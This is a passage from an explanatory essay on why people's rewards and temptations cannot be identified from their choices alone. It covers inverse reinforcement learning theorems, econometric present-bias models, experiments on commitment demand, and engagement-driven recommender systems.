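Whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. The proof uses the reward function R with the largest gap between the best and worst possible totals. The learner's regret under R is the best total minus its own. Under −R the best and worst policies swap places, so its regret is its own total under R minus the worst total under R. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be half of it or more. The person's behaviour can't rule out either R or −R, because each fits that behaviour when paired with some planner.

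For example, suppose a learner must pick either salad or a burger for a diner. One dish is worth 1 to the diner and the other −1, but the learner can't tell which. Picking the worse dish gives a regret of 2, the highest possible. A learner that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever dish is better, and no learner can guarantee a lower expected regret.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

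Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would help the learner. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, and show that three absurd explanations come out among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the burger-eater |
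|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and orders burgers by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they order |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants anything but what they order |

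All three pairs in the table are within a few lines of the shortest possible explanation of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that prints the policy, because any pair that explains the behaviour can be turned into such a program by adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward. And a program that prints the policy needs only a few extra lines to print any of the three pairs.

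The same method shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does −R paired with a planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it is given and then does what p does. Reversing the two signs adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones, mainly because a realistic planner has to describe human biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would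 have to include the size of every such effect. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this argument.

The result about temptation covers fewer reward functions than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it is harder to dismiss. Their theorem relies on planners that no real person has, while the proof about menus needs only the self-control model. A and B are both ordinary people. In the language of planners, A maximises a reward of 2 for salad and 3 for a burger. B has rewards of 4 and 1, and a planner that subtracts 2 from the salad's reward and adds 2 to the burger's before maximising.

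A learner that prefers simpler explanations would always choose A over B, because any description of B has to include the temptation as well as the reward. It would therefore conclude that nobody is ever tempted.

### When the learner knows the bias

One could object that nobody wants the opposite of everything they do, so a learner should consider only realistic planners. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about the planner, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

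The self-control model already restricts the planner in this way, but it leaves commitment utility completely undetermined. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restricts the planner much further, to a single one that the learner knows exactly.

Some people's plans change as time passes. Under *exponential* discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor, so a plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow. No other kind of discounting guarantees this. Experiments suggest that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), so the first steps of delay matter most.

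In Skalse and Abate's example, a visitor to a gym can buy a membership or go home. Having bought it, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise they later enjoy the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0, with k = 1. At the front desk, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

which is better than going home. But once the visitor has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

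The visitor's next step depends on how they deal with this conflict. A *resolute* visitor keeps to the plan that looked best at the desk, so they buy the membership and exercise. A *naive* visitor follows whichever plan looks best at the moment, so they buy the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* visitor foresees that they would not exercise, so they go home without buying. Skalse and Abate turn each type into a behavioural model by using the exponential formula above to add mistakes.

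Suppose the learner knows that a visitor is sophisticated and knows exactly how they discount. It still can't recover the rewards. To see this, compare the visitor with a second one, who does not appear in the paper and for whom exercise is a mild nuisance with no benefits:

| | First visitor | Second visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
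| Value of exercising, once a member | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Value of buying, expecting to go home | −1 | −1 |
| Value of buying and exercising, seen from the desk | 1 | −1 − 1/2 + 0 = −1.5 |

At each decision, both visitors compare −1 with 0. If c = 1, both buy a membership 27% of the time and, when they have one, exercise 27% of the time. But while at the desk, only the first visitor would welcome a contract that forced them to exercise.

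Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for a person who follows any of their three models. Whatever the person's true rewards are, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The theorem requires only that the person's actions sometimes affect which state comes next, and that the exponential discounter gives the next step a different weight than the person does. So a learner designed to act on the person's rewards without their impatience could not work out the correct policy from behaviour alone.

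### The same problem in econometrics

Economists reached similar conclusions independently. In a dynamic discrete choice model, people maximise expected utility over time, but the economist cannot see everything that affects their choices, so their behaviour looks partly random. Rawat and Rust show that, under the usual assumptions, this model gives the same choice probabilities as a leading method of inverse reinforcement learning. The fields differ mainly in their aims. Economists want to predict the effects of untried policies, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, while computer scientists want to train machines from demonstrations.

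Both fields face the same identification problem, even when nobody is tempted. An analyst can always fit the data perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Every state is then worth the same, so the person has no reason to plan ahead and chooses based on immediate reward. This person is a noisy version of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy diner, who wants exactly what they order.

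More generally, let h be any function that gives a number to each state, and let δ be the discount factor. The reward function

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where s′ is the next state, produces the same behaviour as r. It pays the person for entering a state and charges them the same amount for leaving it, so nothing they do can change the balance. But the payments are calculated for one particular environment. If the environment changes, r and r_h can predict different behaviour. In Rawat and Rust's example, engineers infer a reward function from driving in a city, and a car that uses it performs well there but fails on country roads.

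These models represent temptation as *present bias*. A reward t periods away counts for βδᵗ of its value, where δ is the discount for each period of delay and β is an extra factor, below 1, that Chase and Prasad's learner could measure but not interpret. Today, a person compares a reward tomorrow with one the day after using δ alone, because β applies equally to both. When tomorrow comes, β applies only to the later reward, so the person may want to restrict their later choices in advance.

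*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that any values of β and δ fit any choice data if the analyst can freely choose the utilities. The proof works backwards from the last period. Choices in that period reveal its utilities, since there is no future to consider. In the period before, the choice probabilities reveal the sum of current utility and discounted future value. The analyst subtracts the discounted future value, calculated using the assumed β and δ, and calls the rest current utility.

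Suppose a person exercises on 27% of days, so exercising scores 1 less than going home, which has a utility of 0. Their choices on the following day show that exercise makes that day worth 10 more. With δ = 1, the score for exercising is its current utility plus 10β. If β = 1, exercising must have a current utility of −11, and the person skips it because it is not worth the trouble. If β = 1/2, its current utility is only −6, and the night before, the person would have valued a session at −6 + 10 = 4 and wanted to go.

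### When a task gets done

Putting things off until the last minute is not enough to show temptation. Heidhues and Strack (2019) show in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* that a person without any bias may also wait, in the hope that the task will be less trouble tomorrow. So choosing a health plan close to the deadline does not establish that someone is a procrastinator, although some researchers have classified people this way.

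In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person has to complete a task by a deadline, and the net benefit of doing it is a new random draw from the same distribution each day. The observer can't see the draws, but knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day if they haven't already. Heidhues and Strack prove that if these probabilities never fall as the deadline approaches, they fit any β and δ. The proofs cover people who are fully sophisticated or fully naive, but not those in between.

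In a two-day version, someone has to pay a fine today or tomorrow, and pays today if today's hassle is less than β times the average hassle. Suppose they pay today half the time. They could have β = 1 and a hassle that is equally likely to be 1 or 3, or β = 1/2 and a hassle that is equally likely to be 1 or 5. In the second case the average hassle is 3, so they pay today if the hassle is below 1.5, which also happens half the time.

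Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example with a ten-day deadline and a $5 penalty. One person has no present bias, the other has β = 0.7, and their distributions of hassle differ. They are equally prone to delay, and their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than one percentage point.

Economists often deal with this by assuming a standard shape for the hidden distribution. Heidhues and Strack tested this assumption by simulating a person who had no present bias and whose benefits followed a uniform distribution. They gave the analyst unlimited data, the true δ, and the true mean and variance of the benefits. When the analyst assumed other standard distributions, the estimates of β ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, although the true value was 1. Some of the wrong models fitted so well that an analyst with ordinary data would have had no reason to suspect them.

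The model's one testable prediction is that a person who hasn't finished the task becomes no less likely to finish it as the deadline approaches. If the probability falls, something in the model is wrong. But the prediction holds for every value of β, so testing it can't show whether anyone is tempted.

### Assumptions that restore identification

An analyst can recover rewards by assuming more, and the assumptions differ in how far data can check them.

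**Known discounting.** Many economists assume a discount factor. Choice data alone can't test this assumption, because every β and δ fits. Knowing the discounting also isn't enough, as the example of the two gym visitors showed. The analyst also needs an *anchor*, an action in each state whose reward they already know. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of 0. With known discounting and an anchor in every state, only one reward function fits. But a wrong anchor fits the data as well as the right one. In the gym example, anchoring the final state would require knowing in advance what the benefits of exercise are worth, which is what distinguishes the two visitors.

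**Several environments.** Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and others that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards, up to a constant. The proof assumes that the person discounts exponentially and that the analyst knows the behavioural model. A change of environment can also help tell the two gym visitors apart. If the benefits arrive one step later, exercising after joining is worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to the first visitor and still −1 to the second. The first would then exercise about 0.2% of the time and the second about 27%. Data can partly test the assumption that rewards stay the same, because a single reward function has to explain the behaviour in every environment. However, new environments don't help a learner that allows every planner, and new menus don't help with the diners, because A and B already agree on every menu.

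**Exclusion restrictions.** An analyst may know of something that changes an action's future consequences without changing how pleasant it is now. Suppose an employer offers the person who exercises on 27% of days a bonus worth 4, paid the day after exercising. Exercising today then makes tomorrow worth 14 more, rather than 10 more. If β = 1, exercising scores −11 + 14 = 3 and the person does it 95% of the time. If β = 1/2, it scores −6 + 7 = 1 and they do it 73% of the time. The response to the bonus therefore reveals β, if δ is 1.

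Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study restrictions like this for people without present bias. They find that one restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to a single value. They also show that the restrictions have implications that can be tested against data. For instance, if the employer tried several sizes of bonus, all of them should give the same β. But if the prospect of a bonus also made exercise more pleasant today, in proportion to the bonus's size, every bonus would give the same wrong β, and the test would miss the error.

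When δ is unknown too, the example reveals only the product βδ. Separating the two takes at least three periods, because a person uses δ to compare tomorrow with the day after, but will use βδ for the same comparison when tomorrow comes. Abbring and colleagues show that two exclusion restrictions usually identify both factors in principle. In their simulations, however, the product was easy to estimate precisely and the separate factors were not. The separate factors matter because a product of 1/2 could mean that the person is very impatient but never tempted (β = 1, δ = 1/2), or patient but strongly tempted (β = 1/2, δ = 1).

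These arguments are also easy to get wrong. In 2015, Fang and Wang published a proof that such restrictions identify present bias, along with a study of women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later found the main proof incorrect and incomplete, although Abbring and colleagues think the model may still be identified.

**Variables that affect only temptation.** For the diners, the natural equivalent is something that changes the temptation utility v but not the commitment utility u, such as the smell of frying. If the observer can measure choice utility on the same scale with and without the smell, and finds that the smell adds 1.5 to the burger's utility, then the burger's temptation utility has risen by 1.5. But adding any function h to u and subtracting it from v in both conditions would leave the diners' orders unchanged, so the observer can't determine commitment utility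 without knowing that temptation is zero in some condition. Present bias is easier to measure because models of present bias represent temptation with a single number, β, whereas v can be any function.

Orders also can't show whether the smell changes u. The diner might infer from the smell that the burgers are fresh, as Luce and Raiffa's diner inferred from the frog legs that the kitchen was good. The observer could check by asking diners, with and without the smell, which dish they would commit to for another day, but that would be a menu query.

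**Specified biases.** Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman list particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning, and use Bayesian inference to estimate the biases and preferences together, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it. Evans and colleagues also showed that a learner that treats people's errors as random noise makes wrong inferences when people repeat the same mistake.

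Data can test such a model only against rivals that predict different behaviour, and some rivals predict the same behaviour. For example, the naive gym visitor buys a membership and then goes home without exercising. At the desk, they score buying at 1 and going home at 0, and after buying, they score exercising at −1. Someone with no bias would have the same scores if they enjoyed owning a membership (a reward of 1), found exercise a nuisance (−1) and got no benefit from it. The two would even make mistakes equally often. A learner that considers naive hyperbolic discounting can explain the unused membership as a failure of will, but one that doesn't will infer that the person likes owning a membership.

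Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every behavioural model will be wrong to some extent, because a complete model would require answering most of the open questions in psychology. They cite experiments by Chan and others in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Shah and others tried to learn the behavioural model from data before inferring rewards, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

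### Adding what people would pay

An analyst can also collect a different kind of data instead of assuming more. Heidhues and Strack consider asking people each day what they would pay to keep a task open. The value of waiting should fall quickly as the days run out if a person is waiting for an easier day, and more slowly if they are present-biased. In an example with a sophisticated person and a known δ of 1, five days of answers reveal almost nothing about β, but twenty days narrow β to a small range.

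A preference for a tax on one's own choices can be more revealing. Heidhues and Strack describe a person with β = 1/8 and δ = 1 who has three days to complete a pleasant task. Each day the task offers a payoff of 3/2 with probability 3/4, or 1/4 otherwise. On the second day, the person would accept even the low payoff, because waiting is worth only 1/8 of the expected 1.19. A tax of 1/8 on completing the task makes the low payoff just bad enough to turn down. On the first day, the person would want this tax, because it raises the expected payoff from waiting from 1.19 to 1.30, even after the tax is deducted. Someone who expected to stick to their plans would not want the tax, because it would only make the task worse.

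The analyst has to choose the question carefully. The same model implies that a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline if each day's payoff comes from the same distribution, so someone who turned one down could still be badly tempted. Abbring and colleagues recommend studying people's willingness to restrict their own future choices. They knew of no earlier work that had formally used this willingness to identify a dynamic choice model.

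## Experiments on whether people restrict their own options

For at least twenty years, economists have offered people ways to restrict their own later choices. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, count more than 50 studies of how many people accept, and the share ranges from 11% to 93%. Perhaps people are more tempted in some settings than in others, or perhaps acceptance depends on something besides temptation.

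It would help to know what people who accept a restriction would have done without it, but this is hard to observe. Someone who prefers the menu {salad} goes to the salad bar, so nobody sees what they would have ordered if burgers had been available.

### A story that people did not want to be offered

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, avoided this problem by giving many people a menu they had not asked for. Her 120 subjects at New York University first wrote down something strange or incredible that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter glanced at it in front of everyone and acted surprised.

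Subjects then learned about their task, which was to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and type in the latest one when prompted. The task lasted 45 minutes in most sessions and included five prompts, each worth $2 for a correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task could earn money on only four of the prompts.

Before starting, each subject ranked three menus, with ties allowed. {work} removed any chance to read the story, {read} guaranteed the story and the lower pay, and {work, read} left the decision for later. Half the time, the computer assigned {work, read} regardless of the ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, giving subjects with no ties in their ranking a 50% chance of their first choice, 30% of their second and 20% of their third. Ranking a menu higher could only improve its odds, so subjects had a reason to rank honestly. But many who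 wanted {work} were still assigned {work, read} and had to decide later whether to read the story.

| Ranking | Subjects | Read the story, among those given {work, read} |
|---|---|---|
| {work} ≻ {work, read} ≻ {read} (self-control) | 43 | 1 of 27 |
| {work} ∼ {work, read} ≻ {read} (standard) | 11 | 1 of 8 |
| {work} ≻ {work, read} ∼ {read} (Strotz) | 3 | 0 of 2 |
| {work, read} above both others (flexibility) | 41 | 5 of 33 |
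| {work} ≻ {read} ≻ {work, read} (guilt) | 8 | 2 of 6 |
| {read} ≻ {work, read} ≻ {work} | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Any other | 9 | 4 of 7 |

The first row shows the ranking of diner D, who orders salad but would rather not have to resist the burger. This ranking was the most common, held by 36% of subjects. If subjects had picked one of the 13 possible rankings at random, only about nine of them (8%) would have picked this one.

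A person who is indifferent between two menus loses nothing by ranking one above the other, so Toussaert also asked what subjects would give up to swap a lower-ranked menu for a higher one. Some were asked about amounts from 1 to 50 cents, and others about 1 to 10 extra minutes of the task. Of the 43 self-control types, 18 would give up nothing to have {work} instead of {work, read}. When Toussaert reclassified everyone by what they would give up, 28 subjects (23%) had the self-control ranking, which is why she puts the share at a quarter to a third.

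Of the 27 self-control types who faced the choice, 26 left the story unread, as did seven of the eight standard types. An observer who saw only this second stage could not have picked out those 26 from the 71 people who left it unread. Learning that someone did not read the story raises the chance that they are a self-control type only from 31% to 37%. An observer who took reading as the sign of temptation would have done even worse, flagging 16 people, only one of whom was a self-control type.

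Dekel and Lipman showed that someone who always gives in to temptation but doesn't know how strong it will be can have the same ranking as D. To check for this, Toussaert paid subjects for correctly guessing whether another person with their ranking would read the story. Only one of the 43 self-control types guessed yes. Self-control types who were curious about the story paid an average of 20 cents for {work}, while the others paid 7 cents. Those who thought themselves likelier to read it did not pay more. This pattern fits the self-control model, in which the price depends on the strength of the temptation.

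But the average payment among these 43 people was only 14 cents, which equals the expected loss of someone who sees a 7% chance of giving in and forfeiting $2. Toussaert finds that payments and expected losses are close on average but unrelated across individuals, though she warns that her sample is too small to rule out a strong relationship.

Some direct evidence suggested that resisting took effort. Among people assigned {work}, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those assigned {work, read}. However, rankings affected who got which menu, and after Toussaert adjusted for this, the gap was only marginally significant.

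The self-control model doesn't fit everyone. At least 49 of the 120 rankings violate Set Betweenness by placing the combined menu above both of its parts or below both. Most of the people who gave these rankings wanted flexibility, at least when it was free.

### Commitment at a price

Changes of mind are hard to interpret without a record of both stages. People who reverse a choice as its date approaches may be tempted, or they may have been unsure all along what they would want. To compare these explanations, Casari's *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment* (2009) offered subjects both commitment and flexibility, and found widespread demand for commitment.

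Casari concludes that changing preferences explain the reversals better than uncertainty does. But in a later experiment, reported in *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) found widespread reversals together with a demand for flexibility, so a reversal alone is poor evidence of temptation.

Charging for commitment does not settle the matter either. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and others in which 59% of subjects chose commitment when it was free, but almost none would pay 25 cents for it. Those who chose it only when it was free may have had a slight preference for it, or they may have been indifferent and chosen arbitrarily.

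Commitments in ordinary life can involve larger stakes. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered clients of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that locked their money until a date or an amount they chose. Just over 28% opened one. The clients who refused are hard to classify. They may have had no trouble saving, failed to foresee that they would have trouble, or worried about needing the money in an emergency.

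People who accept a commitment may also misjudge themselves. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which people on low incomes opened a savings account and chose their own instalments and the penalty for missing them. The account increased savings considerably on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. They may have known that they needed a commitment but underestimated how strong it had to be, and so chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

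### Limits on phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied a commitment that people could adjust every day. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit after reaching it. Setting a limit was therefore a choice between menus, made the day before.

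Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

The economists model temptation as an extra pull at the moment of use. If a person thinks in advance that x minutes on an app are worth u(x), then when the time comes they choose as if those minutes were worth

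$$u(x) + \gamma x$$

This is the choice utility w, with γx as the temptation utility. Screen time alone couldn't separate the two parts, but the limits can, because people set them before they feel tempted. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits remove self-control problems completely. If the limits remove only some of them, γ is larger than the paper's estimate.

A second treatment measured habit. For three weeks, the experimenters paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the next three, so using the apps less now makes people use them less later. In the model that includes this effect, permanently removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

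The 22-minute figure comes directly from a randomised comparison, while the 31% also depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The high numbers also don't mean that most people were waiting for such a tool. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that 89% of the group used the limits at some point, although nearly a quarter of participants had expressed interest in limits at the start. The surveys had guided people through setting limits to match the screen time they called ideal, and the economists expect the feature would have had less effect without this help.

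### Contracts to visit the gym less

People who accept commitments in order to control themselves should not also accept commitments to do the opposite. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019) with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the only financial reason to prefer it was that it might change their behaviour. Even so, 49% chose it, as did 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

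The same members could also choose $80 on the condition that they visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% did. Nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold, and people who took either kind were more likely to take the other. Temptation does not explain why someone would risk money to be pushed both above and below 12 visits.

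People seem to have understood the offers. Members who expected to visit often correctly judged that they would probably meet a condition requiring more visits and miss one requiring fewer. Excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks, or who chose an obviously worse option, reduced demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%.

Carrera and her co-authors suggest two other causes. Some people like to say yes, or assume that an experimenter wouldn't offer them something useless. Others find the contracts hard to value and make mistakes. Mistakes don't cancel out when the answer is yes or no. If a share s of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly with probability e, the share who take it is

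$$s(1 - e) + (1 - s)e$$

With s = 5% and e = 10%, 14% take the contract, nearly three times as many as want it.

Naivete also makes demand for contracts harder to interpret. Some members received information about their past attendance and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. A version of this treatment that made members' forecasts more realistic reduced demand by 8 percentage points, although demand should have risen if contracts appealed to people who knew their own weakness. A contract is less attractive to someone who sees that they may fail and lose the $80, and 35% of those who took contracts for more visits missed their target.

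The people who wanted the contracts weren't the ones they helped most, either. Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-visit contract to randomly chosen members, including some who had turned it down. The contract added 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who had not. Favara (2026), in *When choice matters*, reports high demand for precommitment to healthy food in Peru and warns that such devices need careful targeting.

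### Asking what a change in behaviour is worth

Carrera and colleagues do not conclude that self-control problems are rare. They measure them in another way, by asking members how often they would visit if the gym paid them for each visit, and how much they would give for that payment scheme. Suppose someone forecasts 8 visits at $2 each and 9 visits at $3 each. If they expect to go exactly as often as they should, the extra dollar is worth about $8.50 to them, since it applies to between 8 and 9 visits. If they would give $10 for it, the remaining $1.50 is what they would pay to make themselves go more. In general, with w(p) for the value of a payment of p per visit and α(p) for the forecast number of visits, this *behaviour change premium*, per dollar of extra payment, is

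$$\frac{w(p+\Delta) - w(p)}{\Delta} - \frac{\alpha(p) + \alpha(p+\Delta)}{2}$$

Someone who likes saying yes may overvalue every payment scheme, but if they overvalue each one by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error. Random errors can make the premium too low as well as too high, so they also average out across people. The more cautious estimate leaves out the step from no payment to $1, where the effect of liking to say yes would not cancel. It implies that members valued an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78. The premium also rose when members learned how much people overestimate their attendance, as it should if it measures self-knowledge.

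The economists combined these answers with data on actual visits under randomly assigned payments to estimate present bias, which choices alone do not identify. They estimated an average β of 0.55, while members acted as if they expected it to be 0.84. The study that did most to discredit commitment contracts as a measure of temptation therefore still found considerable temptation, and people were partly aware of it.

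### Whether noise explains the other results

Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why the criticism applies less to their phone limits. People kept the limits for 12 weeks, whereas gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The amount people would pay for the bonus scheme, a measure close to the one Carrera's team prefers, implied even larger perceived self-control problems than the limits did. People who used the limits more reported more trouble with their phones, whereas choosing a gym contract had little connection with other signs of self-control problems.

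The use of limits over 12 weeks seems the most convincing evidence. Politeness might lead someone to set a limit during a survey, but is less likely to make them tolerate a blocked app every evening for three months. The link with survey answers is weaker evidence, because someone eager to please an experimenter might both set limits and report a problem.

Toussaert's comparison with random rankings rules out thoughtless answering as the explanation for the self-control ranking, but a more plausible kind of noise could produce it. A standard agent who prefers work to reading is indifferent between {work} and {work, read}. If such people broke the tie by tossing a coin, half would look like self-control types and the other half would rank {work, read} first, {work} second and {read} last.

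Comparing the two groups gives a rough check, which is not in Toussaert's paper. The self-control ranking was held by 43 people and the other ranking by 25. Even if all 25 were standard agents breaking ties at random, the same process would account for only about 25 of the 43, leaving 18 people, or 15% of the sample. After the reclassification by payments, the groups have 28 and 13 members, which leaves 12.5%. This method probably overcorrects for noise, since some of the 25 probably did want flexibility. Random tie-breaking also wouldn't explain why curious people paid more to avoid the story. Noise could therefore have considerably inflated the share of self-control types, but it probably doesn't explain the whole share.

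*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a canteen experiment. Across 3,666 lunch choices, people showed no sign of inconsistency over time in their choice of whole meals, yet those who exerted self-control took up a commitment device. Toussaert cites two other field experiments, on food and on gym attendance, in which the people who committed tended to be those who would have resisted anyway. This would happen if many of them resemble D, but also if people with worse self-control were less aware of their problem.

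### Better ways of asking

Some of the variation between studies may come from how people are asked. Suchy and Toussaert observe that take-up tends to be highest when people rank menus, lower when they choose directly between two options, and lowest when they state a price. These studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. To isolate the effect of the method, Suchy and Toussaert designed an experiment around a food-ordering website, for people who would try to follow a diet for five days. Each participant judges seven versions of the website by all three methods, then repeats the whole process. The versions differ only in the kinds of meal they offer. Differences between the two rounds will reveal unstable answers. Participants can say they want more options or fewer, so the questions don't push them towards commitment.

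In *Multidimensional Temptation*, Merone, Suchy and Toussaert (2025) use the full ranking of seven menus to test whether temptations build up as options are added or vary at random, two cases that Set Betweenness excludes. They will also compare the rankings with what people say about their eating and with how they behave.

### One person and a population

An experiment can measure how common temptation is without revealing who is tempted. In the example where 5% of people want a contract and 10% of choices are mistakes, 14% of people accept the contract. An economist who knows the error rate can use that 14% to calculate that 5% want it. But fewer than a third of those who accept want the contract, so any one acceptance is more likely to be a mistake than a wish for commitment.

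Offering the contract repeatedly helps if the mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 people, about 36 of the 50 who want the contract would accept it three times in a row, and only about one of the other 950 would. Politeness is harder to remove, because a person who likes to say yes will do so every time. Offering a contract for the opposite behaviour can expose such people, but may not be enough to identify those who are tempted. In the gym study, members who took only the contracts for more visits did not have a higher behaviour change premium than others. The premium is also unreliable for individuals, with 34% of the separate measurements below zero. A negative value would mean that the person wants to exercise less, but Carrera and colleagues think most of these values are errors.

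A learner that sees only orders can't tell C from D, but experiments could still give it a starting guess. Toussaert's subjects provide a base rate for a comparable choice, though the rate depends on how they are classified. Self-control types outnumber standard types 43 to 11 when subjects are classified by their rankings, but standard types are more common, 36 to 28, when subjects are classified by what they would pay.

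An average can be accurate for a group but wrong for many of the people in it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of their participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If a phone cut everyone's use by 48 minutes a day, the average effect, people in the first group would lose more than 38 minutes of use that they wanted, and people in the second would still spend more than 52 minutes beyond what they had planned.

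## Recommender systems and chatbots trained on users' choices

A recommender system sets a menu for each person, based on a long record of what that person has clicked on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe what goes into such a record in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

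People do all of these things once an item is in front of them, so these are second-stage choices. A system that learns to predict them has learned choice utility, w. It then uses w to decide what to show next, which is a decision about menus.

Dean's diner shows how this can go wrong. The diner's w is 5 for a burger, 4 for salad and 3 for fish, so a delivery app that ranks dishes by w and has room for two will show the burger and the salad. That menu is worth 1 to the diner, while a menu of salad and fish would be worth 3. The diner orders the burger, as the app predicted, so the app's designers see a sale and an accurate model.

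### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading what they want.

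In the model, a user has a deliberate self and an impulsive self, and sees one item after another. Each item is worth u on average to the deliberate self until that self has had enough, after which items are worth nothing to it. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. The time each item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and a hooked user goes on to the next item without deciding to. The deliberate self can leave only after an item that doesn't hook the user, but it also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly foresees how visits tend to go.

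A visit therefore has two parts. The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains u − 1 from each. After that the user stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, losing 1 on each. The average length T and net value S of a visit are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{u-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. With u = 3 and q = 1/2, this is what happens as the platform makes its content more "moreish", which is the paper's word for a higher p:

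| p | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 6 | 0 |
| above 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement peaks at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. A platform that measured only engagement would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

However, longer visits can also be better for the user. If the platform starts from the top row and instead raises q from 1/2 to 2/3, the deliberate self stays interested for longer. The average visit again grows from two items to three, but its value rises from 4 to 6.

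A platform could tell these two changes apart by looking at how often visits of each length occur, but it would still fail in other cases. The length of a visit depends on the sum of two independent waiting times, one set by q and the other by p, so swapping q and p doesn't change how often each length occurs. (This comparison is not in the paper.) When u = 3, visits with q = 3/4 and p = 1/2 last five items and are worth 7 on average. Swapping q and p reduces the average worth to 1. The platform can't learn u from these data either, because u doesn't affect the length of a visit once the user has decided to come.

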